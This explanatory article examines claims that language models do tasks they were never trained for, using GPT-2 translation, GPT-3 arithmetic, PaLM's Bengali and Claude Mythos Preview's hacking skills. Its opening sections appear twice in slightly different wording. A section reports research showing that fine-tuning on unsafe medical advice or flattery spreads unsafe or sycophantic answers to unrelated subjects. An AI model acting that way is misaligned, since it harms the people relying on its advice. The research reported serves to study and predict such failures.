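# Why AI researchers say that models can perform tasks they were never trained for, and why current theory does not explain this

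## What does it mean to say a model was never trained for a task?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and people use them to translate, write software, solve mathematics problems and answer questions. Researchers and reporters often say that nobody trained the models to do many of these things. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* traced most of the field's surprises to models that "learn to do things that they have not been shown how to do". Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* made a similar claim and said that even the inventors could not explain some of the abilities. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that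 a model can learn mathematics in English and then solve problems in French. He compared the state of the field to physics at the start of the twentieth century.

"Trained to do" has several meanings, so the claim that a model was never trained to do a task can be true in one sense and false in another. Knowing what training consists of helps to tell these meanings apart.

### How developers train a language model

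A model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, had a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes its successor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

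The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The training program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. For GPT-3 this went on for 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The number that the program tries to lower is the loss, the average over all N predicted tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct one:

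loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

Suppose for simplicity that each word in the text "Cheese in French is fromage" is one token. The first word is given, so there are four predictions to score. The probabilities here are invented, and the logarithm is natural.

| Preceding text | Correct next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | in | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Cheese in | French | 0.05 | 3.00 |
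| Cheese in French | is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Cheese in French is | fromage | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The four values add up to 6.91, so the loss is 1.73. If an earlier version of the model gave "fromage" a probability of only 0.001, that prediction would add 6.91 to the total instead of 0.69, and the loss on the sentence would be 3.28. The model can remove this difference only by giving "fromage", the French word for cheese, a higher probability after this text, so learning a little French is one way to lower the loss. Nobody marked the sentence as a translation exercise, and the training program treats its last word exactly like its second.

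Radford, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, that a language model can learn a task from examples in its training text. One such example might contain an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation. A translation system is scored only on the French, while a language model is scored on every token, including the French. A model that reached the lowest possible loss on the whole text would therefore also reach the lowest possible loss on the translation. This argument concerns a perfectly trained model, though, and in small experiments Radford and colleagues found that learning a task this way was much slower than learning it from labelled examples. The argument also covers only tasks that the training text demonstrates, so it gives no reason to expect a model to perform any others.

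After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples or by reward. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists several main kinds, including instruction tuning, where the examples are requests paired with good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward reflects people's judgements of the model's answers; and distillation, where one model learns from the output of another. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with two pretrained models and 47,000 mathematics problems. The experimenters train one version of each model on a stronger model's worked solutions, discarding any with a wrong final answer. The other version writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer matches the answer key. In both cases, the experimenters chose mathematics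 as the skill to improve and used an answer key to decide what the model should learn from. Developers also steer pretraining by choosing the text and how much to use from each source, but there the objective is always to predict the next token, whatever the text is about.

### Generalization, and what a prompt can do

Generalization means good performance on cases that were not in the training data. The textbook way to measure it is to treat the training cases as random draws from a source, called the training distribution, and test the model on new draws from the same source. GPT-2 did well by this measure. It predicted web pages held back from training about as accurately as pages it had trained on, so it had not mostly memorized the training pages.

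Test cases that come from a different source than the training data are "out of distribution". Some older benchmarks on which OpenAI tested GPT-2 were clearly so, because they contained shuffled sentences and a rare-word placeholder that appeared only 26 times in 40 billion bytes of training text. The mismatch is usually harder to see, because a language model's training distribution is whatever a web crawl happened to collect, and nobody has a description of it. GPT-3 answered 14.4 percent of one set of factual questions correctly when given only an instruction, and 41.5 percent when its prompt contained examples. Brown and colleagues inferred from these scores that the questions or the style of the answers might be out of distribution.

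An instruction with no worked examples makes a zero-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues illustrated it with translation:

> Translate English to French: cheese =>

In in-context learning, the prompt also contains examples of the task, and the model continues the pattern:

> Translate English to French:
> bread => pain
> milk => lait
> cheese =>

With a handful of examples or more, researchers speak of a few-shot prompt. In neither case do the parameters change. The examples can matter a good deal all the same: GPT-3 scored 25.2 when translating English into French from an instruction alone and 32.6 with 64 example pairs in the prompt. (The scale is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches the wording of human ones.)

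"Zero-shot" describes the prompt, not the training data, though it is easily misread as "without ever having seen the task". Brown and colleagues added a footnote saying that their terms apply whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, repeats this point and observes that practitioners often say "in-context learning" when a model only appears to be learning something new. The meaning of "zero-shot" has also changed. The GPT-2 paper used it for any test that left the model's parameters unchanged. Its "zero-shot" translation test included example pairs in the prompt, which would make it few-shot under the definitions introduced a year later.

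### Four senses of "never trained for"

With these terms in hand, the claim that a model was never trained for a task separates into four.

1. The exact question is new, but the task is familiar. The model has met many additions, though never this one. This is ordinary generalization.
2. Nobody set an objective for the task or supplied labelled answers to it.
3. Nobody deliberately put examples of the task into the training data.
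4. The training data contained no examples of the task at all.

Only the last of these means that the model had nothing to learn the task from. The second is true of nearly everything a purely pretrained model does, so on its own it isn't evidence of anything surprising. Pretraining has one objective, and nobody set a separate one for translation, or even for reciting the alphabet.

GPT-2's ability to translate shows how much these senses can differ. OpenAI tested the model on a standard set of sentences, each of which was most likely new to it. Its training had no translation objective. The developers did not deliberately include translation examples and had even removed non-English web pages from the training text, so they were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all. In the first three senses, GPT-2 was never trained to translate.

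In the fourth sense, the claim is false. Radford and colleagues ran a language detector over the training text and found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one part in four thousand, in pages that the filter had classed as English. They also printed samples from the training text in which people, writing for human readers, gave a French phrase alongside its English meaning. In one, a speaker quotes "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" with a translation in brackets, and in another, a perfume critic compares the word "perfume" with "parfum".

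The result was also modest. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. It is still surprising that the model could translate at all after seeing so little French, but that raises the question of how it learned so efficiently, rather than how it could do a task without any examples.

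Like GPT-2, GPT-3 had no training objective for translation. Brown and colleagues stressed that their single training goal was "not customized or designed for any task in particular". But they included more text in other languages than GPT-2's training data had, amounting to 7 percent of the data by word count, and they reported that the text mixed languages within documents and even within sentences. They did not set out to collect translation pairs, but they included the kind of text in which such pairs occur. Saying only that GPT-3 was never trained to translate is therefore accurate about its objective but would mislead a reader about its data.

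### What has changed since post-training

GPT-2 and GPT-3, as described in their first papers, were only pretrained, so we can say with confidence that nobody set an objective for translation or arithmetic. The models people use in 2025 and 2026 have also been post-trained on a very large number of tasks, with examples written by contractors or generated by other models and rewards for correct answers. For these models, the claim that nobody trained them for a task has to be checked task by task. That includes the task of following a bare instruction, which every zero-shot test relies on and which, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), training with human feedback particularly strengthens. If a chatbot translates "cheese" on request, the ability may come partly from pretraining text, partly from general practice at following requests, and partly from translation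 exercises that a developer included on purpose.

Outsiders can seldom find out whether a model was trained for a task. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. Seven published some form of list of the capabilities they had optimized during post-training. The others tended to name their model's strengths without saying whether they had built them in deliberately. Disclosure about training data was worse. Eight of the 13 scored zero on five questions about the data's size, makeup and availability, and no company adequately reported how far its data overlapped with the tests it used. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released their models' parameters to the public, but each scored only one point out of five on the data questions. IBM scored all five, so disclosing this information is evidently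 possible.

The average score on the whole index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues also replaced more than half of their questions, tightened others and changed the set of companies, so the drop can't all be attributed to growing secrecy.

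## What does it mean to say a model was never trained for a task?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to translate, write software, solve mathematics problems and answer questions. Researchers and reporters often say that nobody trained the models to do many of these things. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* traced most of the field's surprises to models that "learn to do things that they have not been shown how to do". Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* made a similar claim and added that some of the abilities baffle even the inventors. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that a model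 can learn mathematics in English and then solve problems in French. He compared the field to physics at the start of the twentieth century.

"Trained to do" has several meanings, so such statements can be true under one meaning and false under another. Knowing what training consists of helps to tell these meanings apart.

### How developers train a language model

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, such a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI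 presented a year later, had 175 billion.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The training program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. These shifts are meant to lower the loss, which is the average, over all predicted tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

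loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

For simplicity, we can treat each word in the text "Cheese in French is fromage" as one token. The model is given the first word and predicts the other four, and each prediction is scored. The probabilities here are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Preceding text | Correct next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | in | 0.10 | 2.30 |
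| Cheese in | French | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Cheese in French | is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Cheese in French is | fromage | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The four values add up to 6.91, so the loss is 1.73. Suppose that an earlier version of the model gave "fromage" a probability of only 0.001. That prediction would add 6.91 to the total instead of 0.69, and the loss on the sentence would be 3.28. Training reduces the loss from 3.28 to 1.73 by making the French word for cheese more probable after this text. Learning a little French is one way to lower the loss, even though nobody marked the sentence as a translation exercise and the program treats its last word exactly like its second.

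Radford and colleagues turned this observation into an argument. If a training text contains an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation, developers of a purpose-built translation system would score it only on the French, whereas a language model's loss covers every token. A model that reached the lowest possible loss on the whole text would therefore also reach the lowest possible loss on the translation. But this argument concerns a perfectly trained model, and in preliminary experiments models learned tasks this way much more slowly than from labelled answers. The argument also assumes that the text contains translations, so it gives a reason to expect only abilities that the training text demonstrates.

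After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples or by reward. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists among its main strands instruction tuning, where the examples are requests paired with good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward reflects people's judgements of the model's answers; and distillation, where one model learns from another's output. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two versions of each of two existing models were trained on a set of 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learns from complete worked solutions written by a stronger model, excluding those with a wrong final answer. The other is given no worked solutions; it writes its own and is rewarded when the final answer matches the answer key. In both cases,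 the experimenters chose mathematics as the skill to improve and used an answer key to decide what the model should learn from. Developers also choose the text for pretraining and how much comes from each source, but the objective there is always to predict the next token, whatever the text is about.

### Generalization, and what a prompt can do

Generalization means good performance on cases that were not in the training data. The textbook method for measuring it is to treat the training cases as random draws from a source, called the training distribution, and test the model on new draws from the same source. GPT-2 did well by this standard, predicting web pages held back from training about as accurately as pages it had trained on. This is evidence that it had not mostly memorized its training pages.

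Cases that come from a different source than the training data are called "out of distribution". Some older benchmarks on which OpenAI tested GPT-2 clearly differed from its training text, because they contained shuffled sentences and a placeholder for rare words, a string that appeared only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of that text. The mismatch is usually harder to see, because a language model's training distribution is whatever a crawl of the web collected, and nobody has a full description of that. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that the model answered 14.4 percent of a set of factual questions correctly from an instruction alone and 41.5 percent when its prompt contained examples. They suggested that the questions, or the style of the answers, might be out of distribution, but they inferred this from the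 scores.

An instruction with no worked examples makes a zero-shot prompt. The GPT-3 paper illustrated it with translation:

> Translate English to French: cheese =>

In in-context learning, the prompt also contains examples of the task, and the model continues the pattern:

> Translate English to French:
> bread => pain
> milk => lait
> cheese =>

With several examples, researchers speak of a few-shot prompt. In neither case do the parameters change. The examples can matter a good deal all the same: GPT-3 scored 25.2 when translating English into French from an instruction alone and 32.6 with 64 example pairs in the prompt. (The scale is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches the wording of human ones.)

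"Zero-shot" describes the prompt, and the task may still have appeared in the model's training data. Brown and colleagues note in a footnote that their terms don't specify whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, repeats this point and adds that practitioners often say "in-context learning" when a model appears to be learning something new. The meaning of "zero-shot" has also changed. The GPT-2 paper used it for any test that left the model's parameters unchanged, including a translation test with example pairs in the prompt. Under the definitions Brown and colleagues published a year later, that test would be few-shot.

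### Four senses of "never trained for"

With these terms in hand, the claim that a model was never trained for a task separates into four.

1. The exact question is new, but the task is familiar. The model has met many additions, though never this one. This is ordinary generalization.
2. Nobody set an objective for the task or supplied labelled answers to it.
3. Nobody deliberately put examples of the task into the training data.
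4. The training data contained no examples of the task at all.

A model has nothing to learn a task from directly only if its training data contains no examples of the task. The lack of a training objective specific to the task means much less, since this is true of nearly everything a purely pretrained model does, including translation and reciting the alphabet.

GPT-2's translation shows how much the senses of "never trained" can differ. OpenAI tested the model on a standard set of sentences, and any given sentence was most likely new to it. The model had no training objective for translation. Its developers did not deliberately supply examples of translation either, and they had even removed non-English web pages from the training text, so its performance surprised them. In these three senses, nobody trained GPT-2 to translate.

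The claim that the model was never trained to translate is false if it means that the data contained no examples of translation. Radford and colleagues ran a language detector over the training text and found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one part in four thousand, that remained after filtering. They also printed samples in which a French phrase appears with its English equivalent. In one, a speaker quotes "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" with a translation in brackets. In another, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and finds "parfum" somewhat better. People wrote these small examples of translation for each other, without a machine in mind.

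The result was also modest. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than translating word by word with an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. It is still surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all after seeing so little French, but the puzzle is how it learned so efficiently from the examples it had, rather than how it could translate without any.

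GPT-3 still had no training objective for translation, and Brown and colleagues stressed that their single objective was not designed for any particular task. But they had widened the training data to include more text in other languages, which made up 7 percent of the data by word count, and they reported that the data mixed languages within documents and even within sentences. Although they did not set out to collect translation pairs, they included the kind of text where such pairs occur. Saying only that nobody trained GPT-3 to translate correctly describes the objective, but it gives the wrong idea of what was in the data.

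### What post-training changed

GPT-2 and GPT-3, as those papers describe them, were only pretrained, so we can be confident that nobody set an objective for translation or arithmetic. Developers have also post-trained the models that people use in 2025 and 2026 on a very large number of tasks, with examples written by contractors or generated by other models, and with rewards for correct answers, so the same claim now has to be checked for each task. It has to be checked even for following a bare instruction, which every zero-shot test relies on, because RLHF particularly strengthens that skill, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). If a chatbot translates "cheese" on request, its ability may come partly from pretraining text, partly from general practice at following requests, and partly from translation exercises that a developer included on purpose.

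Outsiders can seldom find out whether a model was trained for a task. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. Seven published a list of the capabilities they had optimized during post-training. The others tended to name their model's strengths without saying whether they had built them in deliberately. Companies disclosed less about their data. Eight of the 13 scored zero on five questions about the size, makeup and availability of their training data, and no company adequately reported how far that data overlapped with the tests it used. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released their models' parameters to the public, but each earned only one of the five data points. IBM earned all five, so a company can evidently give this information if it wants to.

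The average score across the whole index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Growing secrecy probably explains only part of the fall, because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of their questions, tightened others and changed which companies they scored.

Developers still say that their models have skills they were not trained for. *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained its model Claude Mythos Preview in the hacking skills it showed, and that these skills followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If this second-hand account is accurate, Anthropic was describing its training objectives, which included programming but not hacking. Whether the training data contained descriptions of past break-ins is a separate question, and Anthropic earned none of the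 five data points in the 2025 index for Claude 4, the Anthropic model it covered.

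## Which abilities surprised the people who built the models?

### GPT-2 reads, summarizes and translates

Radford and colleagues built GPT-2 partly to find out whether a language model would learn tasks that nobody had set for it. Their argument about the loss, described above, led them to suspect that a large enough model would begin to learn the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary writing. They also knew that a model other researchers had trained to write Wikipedia articles had learned to translate names between languages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that a model trained "simply to predict the next word" could read, summarize and translate, which was the kind of result the builders had hoped for.

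Reading comprehension was the strongest of these results. The test, CoQA, pairs each document with a conversation of questions and answers about it. GPT-2 received a document, the conversation so far and the label "A:", and the text it produced next counted as its answer. It scored 55 out of 100 for word overlap with human answers, while people score 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the more than 127,000 questions and answers they had trained on. But its methods were often crude, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

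Some of the CoQA test documents were in GPT-2's training text, including about 15 percent of the news articles. Radford and colleagues estimated that this raised the overall score by one point at most. The questions and answers could not have been in the training text, because CoQA came out after the newest link in the training data.

The researchers prompted GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of each one. People on the web write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short summary. GPT-2 scored an average of 21.4 on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the first three sentences scored 31.6. GPT-2's summaries were poor, and they confused details such as how many cars were in a crash. But the score fell to 15.0 without "TL;DR:", so the prompt did change what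 the model wrote. GPT-2 had presumably learned what usually follows "TL;DR:" from web pages that used it.

Translation is the task on which Radford and colleagues said GPT-2's performance surprised them, because they had filtered non-English pages out of its training data. The model translated poorly, though better into English than into French, which they attributed to its strong command of English. Only after they couldn't explain this result did they check the data and find French that the filter had missed, about one five-hundredth of the amount commonly used in earlier research on translation without paired texts. Their surprise therefore came partly from the mistaken belief that they had removed the French.

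Nobody gave GPT-2 a training objective or labelled answers for any of these tasks. It is less clear whether anyone deliberately put examples into the data. Radford and colleagues chose varied web pages to collect demonstrations of tasks, but they avoided deciding in advance which tasks to include.

### GPT-3 adds numbers it has probably never seen together

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic because they wanted tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain directly. They generated 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists the results, in percent correct:

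| Digits in each number | Addition, instruction only | Addition, examples in prompt | Subtraction, examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 100 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 80.4 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 9.3 | 9.9 |

Brown and colleagues had expected larger models to make better use of examples in the prompt, and they don't describe GPT-3's arithmetic as a shock. The result is still striking because the model was trained to predict plausible text, and any three-digit number is a plausible way to continue a sum. Yet GPT-3 usually gave the correct number, while a version with 13 billion parameters got even two-digit problems right only half the time.

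GPT-3 can't have scored 80 percent by memorizing the test problems, unless its training data contained most of them in a layout that the researchers' search missed, such as a printed table. Brown and colleagues searched the data for their three-digit additions, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and did the same for subtraction. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Wrong answers also tended to look like failed calculations, for example where the model had not carried a 1.

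But the same figures show that the training data did contain addition. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. If 17 in every 2,000 appear in the data, it contains nearly 7,000 different three-digit sums in those two layouts alone, though some matches may have lacked an answer. GPT-3 was not trained specifically to add, and most of the test problems were new to it, but it had plenty of examples to learn from.

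GPT-3 did not learn the column-by-column method that children learn at school. If it had used that method and got each column right 93 percent of the time, it would have scored about 80 percent on three-digit sums, which is close to its real score. But it would also have scored about 75 percent on four-digit sums and 70 percent on five-digit sums, and its real scores were 25.5 and 9.3 percent. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) concludes that GPT-3 had not effectively learned arithmetic, since its skill did not extend to numbers of every length.

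One cause may be the way numbers are split into tokens. A fixed vocabulary splits long numbers at unpredictable places, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), so digits that belong in the same column may not line up. The experiments with number decomposition support this. A GPT-2 model trained further on numbers broken into their parts learned to add and subtract, but without that step the same kind of model did very poorly on four- and five-digit numbers. Putting a few decomposed examples in the prompt did not help GPT-3, which did worse than Brown and colleagues had reported with ordinary examples.

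According to *Language Model Behavior*, models' accuracy at arithmetic also closely follows how often the numbers in a problem occur in large collections of text. GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, which people often type, though it was generally poor with large numbers. This suggests that models do arithmetic using something between memorized answers and a general procedure.

Some of GPT-3's other tests come closer to tasks with no examples in the training data. Brown and colleagues inserted a random punctuation mark or space between all the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. GPT-3 recovered about two thirds of the words with 100 examples in the prompt, but only 8 percent with an instruction alone. They concluded that the model seemed to learn this task from the prompt, because it did poorly without examples and such exercises were unlikely to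 be on the web. They could not be certain that the web contained none. GPT-3 failed almost completely at reading words spelled backwards, even with 100 examples.

### Bad advice spreads to other subjects

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues and Turner and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can make it behave badly on other subjects as well. This is called emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour at odds with what the developers want. Researchers were surprised that the model gave bad advice on subjects where no one had trained it to. With GPT-2 and GPT-3 the ability itself was the surprise, but nobody doubted that a language model could write bad advice.

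Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* whether such spreading follows a rule. They fine-tuned five instruction-following models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on ordinary medical questions paired with unsafe answers. Then they asked the models about cooking, do-it-yourself repairs, cybersecurity and other subjects, and had another language model judge whether each answer was unsafe. They repeated this with extreme sports as the training subject, and again with flattery in place of unsafe advice. Across runs, they varied the amount of data, the length of training and several other settings.

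For each pair of subjects, the rate of bad answers on the training subject went a long way towards predicting the rate on the other one:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads, and α is a constant. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions and 16 percent of repair questions, with a β of 0.5. If further training raises the medical figure to 84 percent, its position rises by 1. The repair position then rises by half as much, from −1 to −0.5, which corresponds to 31 percent. If β were 1, the repair figure would rise to 50 percent.

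In all 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, a single line fitted to the five models' results accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation. A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. These predictions typically accounted for 94 percent of the variation for flattery, but only 67 percent for unsafe advice. When trained on sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

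Standard ways of restraining training, such as penalizing large parameters, hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trained behaviour. Changing which part of the network learned had more effect. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. When Mukherjee and colleagues let fine-tuning change only the first three layers, the slope from medicine to repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when it could change only the last three. Training later layers gave a lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects involving unsafe advice. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the models flattered about as much on new subjects as on the one they were trained on.

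These results make emergent misalignment less mysterious, but still not quite predictable. Developers have to measure the line for a pair of subjects before using it, so they can't use it to predict misalignment in a subject that nobody thought to test. The line also doesn't explain why the behaviour spreads. The most common explanation for these results is that fine-tuning changes the model's "persona", a pattern of behaviour with a short description such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". On this view, a model trained on bad medical answers learns to act like someone who gives bad advice on any subject.

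*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers some causal evidence for an account of this type. It tests how what a model learns under one system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) spreads to other system prompts. The hypothesis is that it spreads further if the persona the model shows under that prompt is close to its default persona, the one it shows with no system prompt. The experimenters first used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under one system prompt as it would by default. This brought the two personas closer together, by a measure taken inside the network, and what the model learned from later fine-tuning under that prompt spread more widely, as predicted.

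Nobody set out to train these models to give unsafe repair advice, and the fine-tuning data contained none. But the pretraining text, drawn from the web, almost certainly included some. A further experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues suggests that the models could already give such advice before fine-tuning. The researchers recorded how a fine-tuned model's internal activity differed between unsafe and safe answers, then added that difference to the original model's activity as it wrote. The original model then gave unsafe answers too, although none of its parameters had changed.

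### Claude Mythos Preview breaks into software

Anthropic's own account of Claude Mythos Preview confirms the second-hand report described earlier, including the explanation that the hacking skills followed from general improvements. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026), published the same day in April, also attributes the hacking skills to the model's skill at programming and reasoning.

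The claim is interesting because the change was so fast. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at turning them into working attacks. In one test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 flaws in the Firefox web browser that its maker, Mozilla, has since repaired. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times.

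A model could do well on known flaws by remembering published solutions, so Carlini and colleagues turned to flaws that nobody had yet reported. Mythos Preview found one that had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Since nobody had reported that flaw, the model could not have recalled a description of it from its training data. Outsiders can check only a little of this evidence so far, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired when Anthropic published its post, and it withheld their details.

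A newly discovered flaw may still be of a familiar kind. Programmers have made the same sorts of mistakes for decades and have written about them extensively, and Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview had not found any entirely new classes of flaw in its software. The model's training data may well have included thousands of explanations of similar flaws, and its training in programming may also have included repairing bugs. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that help the model to repair flaws also help it to exploit them.

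Anthropic's wording most naturally describes its training objectives. It may also mean that nobody deliberately added examples of break-ins, but it does not specify what else the data contained. A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, made a stronger claim than Anthropic's post when it said that Anthropic "didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks".

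Other evidence fits Anthropic's explanation but can't confirm it. In the document released with Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model scored much higher than Opus 4.6 on many tests, as one would expect if its security skills came from general progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, which had already been improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

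How far the model departed from that trend depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence was weaker for finding flaws. Organizations that used the model reported many more serious flaws than before, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than those earlier tools.

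## Was the task really absent from the training data?

On April 16, 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that a Google program had taught itself a language. Correspondent Scott Pelley said the program "adapted on its own" when asked questions in Bengali, which he said nobody had trained it to know. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that after very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali", according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*. The program was PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters.

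BuzzFeed News reported that AI researchers soon objected. The linguist Emily Bender asked how anyone had tested "all of Bengali". Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed to Google's own paper on PaLM, which listed Bengali as 0.026 percent of the training data. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so if the percentage refers to tokens, even this small share comes to about 200 million tokens of Bengali, enough for several hundred novels.

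CBS, which broadcasts the programme, did not comment on the record. A Google spokesman said that the company had never claimed to have left Bengali out of PaLM's training data. He said that Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions. Google was therefore defending a claim about PaLM's training objective rather than Pelley's claim about its data.

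When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated PaLM in 2022, he said that the model "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. Three researchers, two of them at Google, checked this claim against the training data.

### Translations that nobody meant to include

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for text that paired English with any of 44 other languages, including Bengali. They split the training data into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each a document or part of one. They used an automatic tagger to label the language of every token, then kept the pieces that had a stretch of English and a stretch of another language. These made up 1.4 percent of the total.

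Most of these pieces did not contain translations. The researchers read 100 English-French ones and found that 55 mixed the two languages without translating, such as a chat that switched languages, an English article with a French title, or a web page with two unrelated texts. About 20 contained translations, and about 20 more had looser equivalents, such as an English paraphrase of a French passage. The tagger had mislabeled the rest.

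To count the translations, Briakou and colleagues split each bilingual piece into sentences. A neural network called LaBSE turned each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for sentences that have similar meanings, even in different languages. For each sentence in the piece's less common language, a program found the English (or other) sentence with the most similar vector. It counted the two as a translation pair if their vectors were close enough and the sentences passed further checks, such as one on their length.

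This search found more than 30 million translation pairs. Only 0.34 percent of the pieces contained any, but each of the 44 languages had thousands. Pichai's statement was therefore wrong, unless nearly all of the Bengali matches were false. Briakou and colleagues warn that their tools may make more mistakes in languages with little text online. They checked the quality of the pairs only for French, by training a translation system from scratch on 3.3 million of them. That system did almost as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. The total is probably too low, because the search ignored translated words and phrases, pairs that did not involve English, and languages outside the 44.

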